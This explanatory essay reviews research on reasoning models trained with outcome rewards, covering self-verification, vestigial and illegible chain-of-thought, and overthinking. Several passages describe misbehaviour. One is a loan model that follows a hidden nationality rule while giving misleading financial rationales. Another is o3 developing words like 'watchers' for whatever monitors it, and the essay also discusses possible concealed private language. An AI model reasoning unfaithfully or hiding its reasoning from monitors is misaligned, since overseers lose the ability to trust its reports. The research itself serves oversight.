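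One problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. (The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12.) The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. The model responded, "Wait, no, that's not quite right," and returned to the condition in the problem.

In most settings, the models got nearly every problem right in at least five of the eight continuations. The strongest two kept over 99 percent accuracy even after five wrong steps, separated by some of their own reasoning. Before any interruption, about 15 percent of their sentences expressed doubt. This share jumped after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. It rose least after harmless changes, such as a correct step from another model.

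This is good evidence that doubt responds to the content of the reasoning, since a fixed habit of doubting would not increase after an error and then stop. But random characters and Wikipedia text also produced a lot of doubt, so the models may partly have been reacting to anything that looked out of place. A model's own mistakes look much more natural. Every model had also already solved all the problems, so a model could recover by redoing the calculation without noticing the error.

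Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model reworded the reasoning so far, it removed many of the expressions of doubt, and the original model continued in the same confident style. Only about 8 percent of its later sentences expressed doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. In several models, the reasoning also became about 60 percent shorter. This suggests that doubt helps, but also shows that how much a model doubts depends on the style of the preceding reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues also tried adding "Wait" after each interruption. On logic problems, this improved results by about 20 points when the models had been led onto an unrelated topic early on, but by less than a point after a wrong step.

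### How an unreliable check can raise accuracy

A check does not have to be very good to be worth making. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, analysed a simple system that solves a problem in a series of steps. Each step it proposes is right with probability μ. It then checks the step, and tries again if the check rejects it. The check wrongly rejects a share r of right steps and wrongly accepts a share w of wrong ones. One wrong step that gets through ruins the answer. The probability that an accepted step is right is

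μ(1 − r) / [μ(1 − r) + (1 − μ)w]

This is higher than μ exactly when r + w < 1, that is, when the check accepts right steps more often than wrong ones.

Suppose each step is right 90 percent of the time, and a check misses half of the wrong steps and rejects a tenth of the right ones. An accepted step is then right 94 percent of the time, and over ten accepted steps the chance of a right answer rises from 35 to 55 percent. Yet the check accepts 86 of every 100 steps, and nine of the 14 it rejects are right. Checks that usually confirm a step, and are often wrong when they reject one, can still make a large difference when they are spread through a long calculation.

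A check that approves everything, the purest form of verification ritual, has r = 0 and w = 1. These sum to exactly 1, so the check takes time without affecting accuracy.

The result assumes that attempts are unlimited and that a second attempt at a step is as likely to succeed as the first. Yu and colleagues show that the condition is stricter if a rejection is a sign that the model does not understand the step. When the length of a response is limited, rejecting correct steps is usually worse than accepting wrong ones, because every unnecessary rejection uses some of that length on another attempt.

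An experiment with tiny networks may explain how outcome rewards can turn a useful check into one that rarely changes the answer. The researchers trained the networks to multiply numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles, and to check each step as they went. The table shows the results of applying GRPO to a network with four million parameters, tested on multiplying six- to eight-digit numbers.

| | Before GRPO (%) | After GRPO (%) |
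|---|---|---|
| Right steps that the check rejects | 23.6 | 1.8 |
| Wrong steps that the check accepts | 2.4 | 55.5 |
| Accuracy without checks | 56.9 | 73.6 |
| Accuracy with checks | 62.2 | 77.0 |

The network got better at multiplying, but its check became much more lenient and added less to its accuracy. The same pattern appeared in 20 of the 25 cases in which the false rejection rate fell by more than five points.

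Learning to check also improved the networks' first attempts, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment. Extra training in labelling steps as right or wrong raised the smallest network's accuracy on these multiplications from 2.0 to 52.7 percent, even when it made no checks during the test.

In another experiment, a network could either check each step or skip the check, and during GRPO the researchers replaced its verdicts with ones that had fixed error rates. They tested two sets of verdicts, both of which accepted 10 percent of wrong steps. When the verdicts also rejected 10 percent of correct steps, the network came to check 59.8 percent of steps. When they rejected 40 percent, it stopped checking altogether. Even those checks would have raised accuracy with unlimited attempts, but the network had a limited number.

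Outcome rewards can therefore match the amount of checking to its usefulness, at least in a very small network. However, this took 25 rounds of training, so it does not show that a trained model would check less if it found out that its checks had become useless.

### Where checking makes a difference

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing checks at different stages. The first answer already benefits from any checks made on the way to it, so checking can help overall even if later checks rarely correct that answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counts an average of 19.1 checks during the work and 6.1 checks of the whole answer per chain of thought. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the new version was more likely than the old one to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer.

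This is compatible with Long and colleagues' finding that at least 85 percent of rechecks confirm the earlier result. If a tenth of 19 checks fix something, each chain of thought contains about two corrections, and either mistake could have made the answer wrong if left uncorrected. The two studies define checks differently, so the comparison is rough.

Whether checking helps also depends on how hard the question is. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model was prompted to reflect on questions that required combining several facts. On the hardest questions, reflection helped fairly consistently unless all the model's candidate answers were right. On easy ones, it helped only when most of the candidates were wrong, and otherwise had little effect or did harm. In the formula for the value of a check, a high p means that checking has few errors to fix and could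 make many right answers wrong.

Even on hard problems, a few checks probably account for most of the benefit. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports that repeated rounds of reflection on AIME 2025 problems sharply raised the chance of a right answer in some cases, but left it unchanged or lowered it in others. An average over all the checks would hide the few that were valuable.

An answer can also stay the same after a check for more than one reason. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examines ten models acting as agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents tried to verify over 99 percent of their completed solutions. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93 percent of the time, but the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. A check that finds a real error is not a ritual, even if the agent then fails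 to repair the error and the final result is still wrong.

The evidence that checking is a ritual is therefore strongest for repeated checks of a finished answer to an easy problem, and weakest for checks in the middle of a hard one, where models make more mistakes and seem less certain. Still, Long and colleagues' experiment suggests that models recheck too much while they are still working on a problem.

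### Testing whether checking responds to its usefulness

A decisive test would measure whether a model checks less when checking becomes useless and more when errors become likely. Before and after each change, researchers could cut off the model's reasoning just after an intermediate result or a final answer and sample many continuations to see how often it starts a check.

As in the contingency test, the researchers could make checking useless by stating in the prompt that a calculator has already confirmed the result. To make an error likely, they could swap in a wrong result from the model's own failed attempts, which would look more natural than an error written by another model. Suppose the model normally checks 60 percent of the time. If the rate falls to 10 percent after the calculator's confirmation and rises to 90 percent after the error, the model is using checks as a tool. If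 the rate stays near 60 percent in both cases, and the model can report what the calculator confirmed, the check is a ritual. The results could easily differ between intermediate steps and final answers, so they should be measured separately.

Von Recum and colleagues came close to running half of this test when they found that doubt rose more after a wrong step than after a right one from another model. None of these experiments ran the other half, in which a trained model must learn that its checks are now useless.

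It also requires a careful control, because unrelated changes to a prompt can affect how much a model checks. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) had a model continue nearly finished reasoning with or without a large amount of extra text in the prompt. The problem and the reasoning so far were the same in both cases, so the need for a check was too. The model ended its reasoning in 46 percent of continuations with the extra text, compared with 21 percent without it, and words like "wait" became less common with the extra text. A drop in checking after the calculator's confirmation would therefore mean little if an equally long, irrelevant sentence produced the same drop.

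## Stereotyped phrases and leftover reasoning

Besides redundant checks, reasoning models write stock phrases, irrelevant arguments and sometimes strings of words with no apparent meaning. Some of this text may be vestigial reasoning, which training reinforced but the model does not use to reach its answer. Some may also contribute to the answer in ways a reader cannot see, so researchers have to change or remove the text and see what happens to the answer.

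### Biddulph's argument

In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph (2025) writes that he used to expect reinforcement learning to trim a chain of thought until every token was useful. He now thinks the process is too crude for that, because a pattern only has to accompany right answers to spread, as in the GRPO calculation.

Early in training, useful reasoning accompanies right answers because a model that writes down the right rule will probably follow it. But the same rewards also strengthen the internal computation that produces the answer. If the task is simple, the model may learn to find the answer in a single forward pass (one run through the network), without using the text. Attempts with useful and useless reasoning then succeed equally often, so the reward stops favouring either. Nothing removes the text that earlier rewards made common, so it remains, like a vestigial organ.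 Biddulph therefore suggests asking why such text was associated with high rewards in training, instead of assuming that it helps the model now.

The argument assumes that the model can learn the task without writing anything, which is plausible for a simple rule but not for a long proof. It also assumes that extra words carry no penalty.

### The loan experiment

Biddulph's main example comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to act as a loan officer. Each application gave the applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, occupation, income and expenses. They prompted the model to judge whether the applicant would repay, write out its reasoning, and recommend approval or rejection. But the reward followed a hidden rule of approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. A recommendation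 that matched this rule earned 2 points, and there were smaller rewards for format. No reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5 percent of 2,000 new applications. It mentioned nationality in 43.9 percent of responses, compared with 42.8 percent before training, mostly when repeating the applicant's details, and never gave it as a reason. Instead, it described the same finances differently depending on the applicant's nationality. The researchers wrote two applications from a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, changing only his nationality. The model called the deficit a minor concern for the Canadian but cited a high risk of default for the American.

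In experiments with other hidden rules, training usually made the model use the relevant attribute in its reasoning more often if doing so had tended to go with right answers before training, and less often if it had gone with wrong ones. Biddulph explains this with a rule that approves only applicants who spend more than they earn. An untrained model that discusses income will usually favour people with money left over, which is wrong under this rule. Attempts that ignore income or play it down succeed more often, so training reinforces them. The changes were modest, and the researchers found it hard to judge when a response was really using an attribute.

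At Biddulph's request, Arditi then made the trained model give its recommendation without reasoning first. Accuracy fell from 99.5 percent to 73.6 percent with the original prompt and to 81.3 percent with a prompt that no longer asked for reasoning. Half the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The model therefore kept about 48 percent of its advantage over guessing with the first prompt and 63 percent with the second. Biddulph attributes the loss to the unfamiliar format and regards the reasoning as vestigial.

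Another of Arditi and colleagues' results counts against him. They took 1,200 applications for which the model's reasoning had not mentioned nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, and left the reasoning unchanged. The model's new recommendation matched the original about 85 percent of the time. If it had been ignoring its reasoning, nearly all the recommendations should have changed. Its remarks about money conveyed the decision to the final answer, even though they did not state the real reason for it. The model could usually reach its decision without the reasoning, but it usually followed the reasoning when it was there, even after the prompt had been changed, so the text was not vestigial in the strict sense.

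### Tasks that a model can learn without reasoning

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* reports clearer cases from training a small Qwen model on 40 tasks, many of them puzzles. To measure how much an answer depended on the reasoning, the researchers cut the reasoning off at each token and made the model answer. They compared the probability of its final answer at that point with the probability after the full reasoning. This dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks.

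The researchers also trained models to answer the same questions without reasoning first. On tasks where the written reasoning had become both unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to follow, these models did better by about five percentage points on average. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned did better by about 18 points.

The model could still learn useful reasoning on tasks where its answers had come to depend very little on the leftover text. On eight such tasks, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's worked explanations before reinforcement learning. With 64 or more examples, the answers came to depend much more on the reasoning, and accuracy rose from about 30 percent to between 50 and 63 percent. Outcome rewards alone had not produced this change because the model rarely wrote better reasoning that they could reinforce.

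### Would a length penalty remove it?

A commenter on Biddulph's post objected that the examples came from special conditions. Some came from models tested on unfamiliar inputs, and others from training with rewards that depended on the reasoning as well as the outcome. The commenter expected useless text to mostly disappear if training rewarded only the outcome and strongly penalized length, and attributed R1's long reasoning to the lack of such a penalty.

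Biddulph agreed that a length penalty would probably solve the problem, though he noted that it would technically reward the process and not just the outcome. He still advised against it because it might encourage a model to hide more information in fewer words. In the loan experiment, he expected the penalty to eventually eliminate the reasoning. Readers would then lose even an unreliable record of what the model used to consider.

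### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, writes much stranger chains of thought. It uses "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade" in odd places, sometimes repeatedly. In *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, 1a3orn (2025) reports that "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning about science puzzles as in ordinary human text. In one transcript, the model repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and returned to the question.

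Some of o3's unusual vocabulary became more common during reinforcement learning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined versions of the model from before it had any safety training. Early versions rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", but later versions used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be monitoring or grading the model. The words had acquired a fairly specific meaning, which the researchers could identify only by reading many transcripts. The researchers contrast these words with "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appear when the reasoning breaks down.

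In a 2026 online debate about unintelligible reasoning, a researcher who had studied o3's transcripts argued that the long repetitions came mostly from later safety training, which fine-tuned the chain of thought directly. According to the researcher, training for capabilities had changed the meanings of words but had not produced such extreme repetition. If this is right, outcome rewards could explain "watchers" but not a long string of "disclaim".

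### Shorthand, drift and accidents

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning. The most worrying for monitoring is that the model has developed a more efficient private language, in which case the strange words carry information and removing them should greatly reduce accuracy. The words could also be what 1a3orn calls spandrels, accidental by-products like the red socks an athlete keeps wearing because he once won in them. Removing such words should make little difference. Or they could be filler that provides a context refresh, putting some distance between the model and a stalled line of reasoning. Removing the filler should then do moderate harm, and models that can use outside tools should produce less of it, since tool calls also break up repetitive reasoning.

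The typology also includes deliberate concealment. If that were the cause, odd words should be more common when people are likely to be reading, but "marinade" was somewhat less common in tests of alignment than in the science puzzles. Language may also drift because nothing in training constrains it, in which case rewarding ordinary language should not reduce performance. DeepSeek found that its reward for keeping to one language slightly reduced R1's performance, which suggests that drift is not the whole explanation. Finally, two learned routines may interfere with each other, but this should happen mainly on unusual questions. These causes can combine. For example, a word might first appear by accident and later become useful.

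A participant in the 2026 debate tested whether shorthand saves tokens in DeepSeek-V3.2, which was trained with a length penalty. In a puzzle about animals, the model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". Each full word is a single token, while each abbreviation takes two. One passage took 92 tokens in the model's shorthand and 89 in full words. The model seems to have copied how people write quick notes.

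Some direct evidence also supports accidental reinforcement. According to Meta's report on its coding model CWM, which Schoen quoted in a comment on 1a3orn's post, gibberish usually earned lower rewards and became less common early in training, but it could increase later when successful attempts happened to contain it.

The debate did not settle how common such text would be if developers didn't train models to reason readably. One side pointed out that most other models' reasoning is much closer to ordinary English than o3's, which suggests that something peculiar happened in OpenAI's training. The other side replied that the developers of those models may have trained the reasoning to be readable. Developers disclose too little about their training for outsiders to decide between these views.

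### Does illegible reasoning help?

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) studied 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions and in larger models within the same training paradigm.

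Jose also cut the reasoning off where its legibility fell below a threshold and had the model continue from the remaining text. Accuracy fell by 53 percent, which is evidence that the strange text contributes to the answer. However, the cut removed everything after that point, so the result does not show that the strange words themselves were responsible.

The blogger nostalgebraist found a more serious problem when repeating the R1 experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Jose had accessed R1 through an outside company's servers. When nostalgebraist used another company's servers and kept the rest of the set-up the same, the average illegibility score assigned by GPT-4o fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40 to 29 percent overall and from 78 to 48 percent on the questions that had originally produced the least legible reasoning.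 Much of R1's gibberish therefore probably came from a badly configured server rather than from its training.

Jose accepted that faulty set-ups had contaminated his results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still saw signs that models got some use out of illegible reasoning, and noted that it could be worse than clear reasoning but better than none. The 53 percent drop is therefore a reason to test strange text before dismissing it, but it is weak evidence about what outcome rewards produce.

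More controlled experiments show that written reasoning can help a model reach correct answers even when the reasoning is invalid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems with worked solutions that a program could check. On problems with 23 operations, longer than any in training, a model trained on solutions with 10 percent shuffling scored 60.1 percent, while one trained on intact solutions scored 58.0 percent. None of the solutions written by the model trained on shuffled text passed the program's check. With 30 percent shuffling, accuracy fell to 27.8 percent.

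Another model was trained on problems paired with solutions to entirely different problems. It solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only about 20 percent of those with fifteen, compared with 98.8 percent for the model trained on intact solutions. Always answering zero would score about 15 percent. The irrelevant text did no harm when the model could solve a problem without reasoning, but it could not replace the steps of a long calculation. This limit varies by task. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports planning problems on which models trained on swapped solutions did as well as or better than those trained on correct ones. All these models learned by imitation, so the results show how text can help a model, but not what training with rewards would select.

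### OpenAI's goblins

A phrase can also become a habit because training directly rewards it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4.

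Most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", an optional personality with instructions to be playful. It accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions, so they were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained the personality with a reward for suitably nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company examined, that reward tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses to the same problem without those words.

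The reward here was for style rather than outcome. In the loan experiment, a phrase could spread because it happened to accompany right answers, but here the creatures themselves probably helped to earn the score. The case is therefore poor evidence for Biddulph's account of how useless text arises, though it is better evidence about what happens to a verbal habit once it has formed.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. OpenAI also says that rewarded responses containing goblins became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the word even more likely. It found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with others that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

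The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creatures out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did, despite never having had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of the creatures. The habit continued after the conditions that had rewarded it were gone, as lever pressing did in the extensively trained rat.

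### Deletion, substitution and resampling

The simplest way to test whether text matters is to delete it, but the result can be misleading. The model may do badly because the edited text looks unfamiliar, as Biddulph suspected of the loan model, or it may do well because it writes the same idea again a few lines later.

A substitution test changes the content of the text without removing it. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) slightly changed the numbers in a reasoning step, made the model answer immediately, and measured the change in the probability of its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered, then averaged the two changes. Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.30 to 0.20 when they are altered. The step's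 score is then (0.02 + 0.10)/2 = 0.06.

On MATH problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35 percent of those by the far larger Kimi-K2.6. These low-scoring steps included calculations and checks that looked useful. For another large model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring ones quickly reduced it.

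This method works best for calculations. A phrase like "wait" contains no number to change, and it may help by affecting what the model writes next. The test would not detect that effect because it makes the model answer immediately after the step.

Resampling can detect leftover reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) goes back to a sentence, has the model write a different one, and lets it continue to a new answer. The researchers do this many times and compare the answers with and without the original idea. If the idea comes back later in the text, they resample until it no longer does and count the attempts. The model might have written the new sentences anyway, which seems to matter. When the researchers inserted sentences into reasoning about a decision, handwritten sentences were about twice as likely as resampled ones to have no effect on the nearby text.

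Resampling, too, can mislead when a phrase is persistent. The attempts that avoid "disclaim" to the end may be the ones in which the model was already doing well, so they could succeed more often even if the word had no effect.

To study strange vocabulary, researchers could remove the odd words in one set of attempts and replace them with meaningless filler of the same length in another. Comparing the two would be more informative than using either alone.

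| What the odd words do | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after replacement with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Carry information | Falls | Falls |
| Provide extra computation or a break from earlier text | Falls | Little change |
| Nothing | Little change | Little change |

The filler would have to be text that doesn't disrupt the model's reasoning, since random characters made the models in von Recum and colleagues' experiment start expressing doubt about their work.

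The clearest examples of idle text so far are the vague reasoning on tasks that a model can learn to answer immediately and many of the steps that Zhao, Sun and colleagues could remove. The loan model's remarks about money were functional, because changing the nationality while keeping the remarks usually did not change the decision. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" had meanings in o3's reasoning, but that does not show how much they affected its answers. The repeated "disclaim" looks idle, but researchers outside OpenAI cannot test this by editing o3's reasoning and rerunning it. Nor can they test it on the company's open model, GPT-OSS 120B, which does not share the vocabulary.

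## Overthinking and the decision to stop

Overthinking means continuing to reason when further reasoning is no longer worth the extra time and compute. To judge whether a model should have stopped, researchers need to estimate how much another step was likely to help at that point and compare this with the time and compute it required. Neither a long chain of reasoning nor a check that left the answer unchanged is enough to show overthinking. A hard proof, for example, may need every line.

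### The value of another step

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this comparison in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and related work. They treated each step of thinking as an action that costs time or energy and may lead to a better decision. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation c for an agent with beliefs b as

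VOC(c, b) = E[max U(a′ | b′) − max U(a | b)] − cost(c)

Here b′ is what the agent believes after the computation, and U is the expected value of an action given those beliefs. The bracket compares the best action after the computation with the best action before it, and E averages over the possible results. When no computation has a value above zero, the agent should stop thinking and act.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and a model has an answer that is 98 percent likely to be right. It could run a check that corrects half of all wrong answers and spoils 0.2 percent of right ones. Checking would raise the expected score by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.002, or about 0.008, so the model should check if there is no penalty for thinking. With a penalty of 0.02 for the check, checking would lower the expected score by about 0.012, and the model should answer at once.

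The penalty for each step also limits how long it makes sense to continue. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that the best policy's average number of steps is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per step. In this example, perfect information is worth at most 0.02, so the best policy takes on average no more than one step when the penalty is 0.02, and no more than 20 when it is 0.001. The theorem sets no limit when the penalty is zero.

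Hay and colleagues point out that judging one step at a time tends to end deliberation too early, because changing one's mind may take several computations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) accordingly defines the value of a step as the gain from taking it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computation used in the whole sequence. Hay and colleagues also show that the best policy can occasionally run for a very long time when the evidence keeps returning to a tie. One long chain of thought is therefore weak evidence of overthinking, and researchers need averages over many problems.

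### What thinking costs during training

*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) describes three versions of the stopping problem, in which a thinker faces a penalty for each step, has a fixed budget, or must continue until it can certify its answer. Training with an outcome reward and a maximum response length is closest to a fixed budget, because tokens carry no penalty until the model reaches the limit. Any check with a positive gain is then worth making, even one that gains 0.008.

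Chen, Li and Zou's formula for how rewards select strategies indicates how strong this effect could be. With their typical penalty of β = 0.001, a reward gain of 0.008 multiplies the odds of checking by exp(8), or about 3,000. If the reward also subtracted 0.02 for checking, the formula would instead divide the original odds by about 160,000, so a deduction too small to matter on any single question could reverse the model's behaviour.

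Real training may not get that far on easy questions. If a model answers correctly 98 percent of the time, about 72 percent of 16-rollout groups will contain only correct answers, and these groups give GRPO no learning signal. The model probably learns to check mainly on harder questions, where checking helps more, and carries the habit over to easy ones.

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that rewarding correctness while ignoring the computation used to generate an answer encourages habitual overthinking. If they are right, a model's stopping rule reflects how training weighed correctness against computation. It would not stop sooner for a user who pays for every token and has to wait for the answer, unless something in the prompt led it to.

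### Length bias in GRPO

GRPO can also favour longer responses by accident. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, noticed that it divides each rollout's contribution to an update by the rollout's length. If a rollout has score A and contains L tokens, each token receives a weight of

A / L

Suppose a group contains two right rollouts, which score +1, and two wrong ones, which score −1. Each pair has one rollout of 500 tokens and one of 5,000. Each token gets a weight of +0.002 in the short right answer and +0.0002 in the long one, so training favours shorter right answers. The weights are −0.002 in the short wrong answer and −0.0002 in the long one. Because the long wrong answer gets only a tenth of the penalty per token, the model learns to write longer answers when it is wrong.

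Liu, Chen and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Responses grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising. Once the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but mostly stopped growing under Dr. GRPO, which also made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Part of the growth in R1-Zero's responses, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning, may therefore have come from the algorithm.

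It is less clear how much the bias matters in practice. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect in GRPO, because right and wrong samples contribute about equally, but a stronger effect in GSPO, a later algorithm. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right ones, as Liu, Chen and colleagues' account predicts. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes Dr. GRPO and DAPO, a related correction, as only partial solutions.

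The bias cannot easily explain overthinking on simple questions. When a model almost always answers correctly, dividing by length favours short responses. The pressure towards long responses comes from questions the model often fails, so it would have to spread from those questions to the easy ones.

Some of the behaviour also appears before reinforcement learning training. When Liu, Chen and colleagues gave mathematics problems to R1-Zero's base model, one response included "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

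### Simple sums and unanswerable questions

The best-known example of overthinking comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, December 2024). When asked for 2 plus 3, QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, produced 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution was right and took 39 tokens. Later ones confirmed it by subtraction, in binary and in Roman numerals.

The researchers then examined QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems. When a response contained a correct answer, the first solution was correct in over 92 percent of cases. On MATH-500, R1 averaged 4.6 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.9 at the two hardest, although it wrote more tokens overall on the harder problems. Kang and colleagues later also found more repetition on easier problems when they looked at repeated candidate answers.

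Unanswerable questions provide a cleaner test, because further reasoning has almost no value once the model notices that the question can't be answered. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and also wrote formulas with undefined variables. When asked only for the value of *a*, R1 reasoned for thousands of tokens and answered 2.

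| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Recognized in its answer that the problem was unsolvable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (non-reasoning) | 212 | 202 | 46.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5 |

R1 usually detected that something was missing from the problem. In 95.5 percent of its responses, the chain of thought expressed doubt that the problem had a solution, on average in about the second paragraph. The chain of thought then went back over the question, proposed what the user might have meant and questioned those proposals. Continuing to reason after detecting the gap is one of the better signs of a habit. But o1 responded that it could not solve these problems more often than any of the non-reasoning models did, so training a model to reason at length does not always make it continue in this way.

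R1 may also have continued because of how it was trained. In training with outcome rewards, every problem normally has a reference answer, so a model gets no reward for declaring a problem unsolvable but might get one for guessing the missing number. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to decline to answer. Guessing was sensible in training but became a mistake when the questions were unsolvable, just as pressing the lever became a mistake when the food went bad.

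Fine-tuning can also easily pass the pattern from one model to another. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on 50 of R1's responses to the undefined formulas. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned model wrote longer responses to both complete and incomplete problems, and it recognized the incomplete ones less often. Fifty examples were probably too few to teach the model much about the value of thinking, but they were enough to make it stop later.

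### Reasoning past the right answer

Real models can do worse by thinking longer, even setting aside the extra time and compute. On the same terms, an ideal agent would not do worse on average, because it can always ignore a result that doesn't help.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, wrote questions such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. The answer was always 2, but the prompts also included irrelevant statistics or computer code. To compare different lengths of reasoning, the researchers either asked for different amounts of it (the controlled version) or collected five responses to each question and ranked them by length (the natural version).

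As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy on questions with irrelevant statistics fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent in both the natural and controlled versions. With five distractors, R1's accuracy fell from 70 to 30 percent in the natural version but showed no such fall in the controlled one. R1's longest responses may therefore have been long because its reasoning had already gone wrong. Claude Opus 4's results are better evidence that the extra reasoning itself reduced accuracy.

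The researchers designed these questions to provoke the problem. On standard sets of arithmetic problems, including one set with irrelevant details, the models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer. On a task of predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on irrelevant features, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often models reach a right answer and then lose it. They cut off each chain of thought after every line, made the model answer immediately, and found the earliest point where it answered correctly. They called the reasoning after that point verbose overthinking if the final answer was also right, and harmful overthinking if it was wrong.

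On AIME 2025, the reasoning model Qwen3 scored 25.0 percent without reasoning and 58.3 percent with its normal reasoning. If it had always stopped at the first right answer, it would have scored 91.7 percent, using about 30 lines on average instead of 373. Nobody could use this stopping rule, because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

The 91.7 percent figure also overstates what better stopping could achieve. A model that wavers among several candidates gets credit if it passes through the right one at any point, even if it had no good reason to prefer it. Caldarella and colleagues reply that random wavering should produce more early right answers on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier. In their tests with images, harmful overthinking was more common on open questions (24 percent) than on multiple-choice questions (11 percent). This is evidence against blind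 guessing, but a model can also waver between a few plausible answers to an open question.

A stopping rule that a developer could use in practice did much less well. The researchers stopped several models that reason about images as soon as their answers had stayed the same for five steps. The average length fell from 17.2 to 8.9 steps, but accuracy fell from 66.5 to 64.3 percent, so the later steps were useful on average. Stopping early gave up 2.2 percentage points of accuracy to save 8.3 steps, which means the models were overthinking only if each saved step was worth more than about 0.27 percent of the value of a right answer.

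### When long reasoning is sensible

The strongest defence of long reasoning is that a model has to decide whether to continue without seeing the answer key, and a problem that looks simple may contain a trap. Suppose one in 20 apparently easy questions contains a trap, and long reasoning raises accuracy on those from 20 to 80 percent but makes no difference to the others. If the model can't tell them apart, reasoning at length gains an average of 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 per question. If the penalty for the extra length is 0.02 per question, the model should reason at length every time, though 19 of every 20 long chains of thought will look wasteful afterwards.

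The argument for checking is stronger when the stakes are higher. The check that gained 0.008 was not worth 0.02, but it would be if a right answer were worth more than about 2.5 times as much. A few thousand extra tokens are worth using to avoid a mistake in a drug dose or a bank's software.

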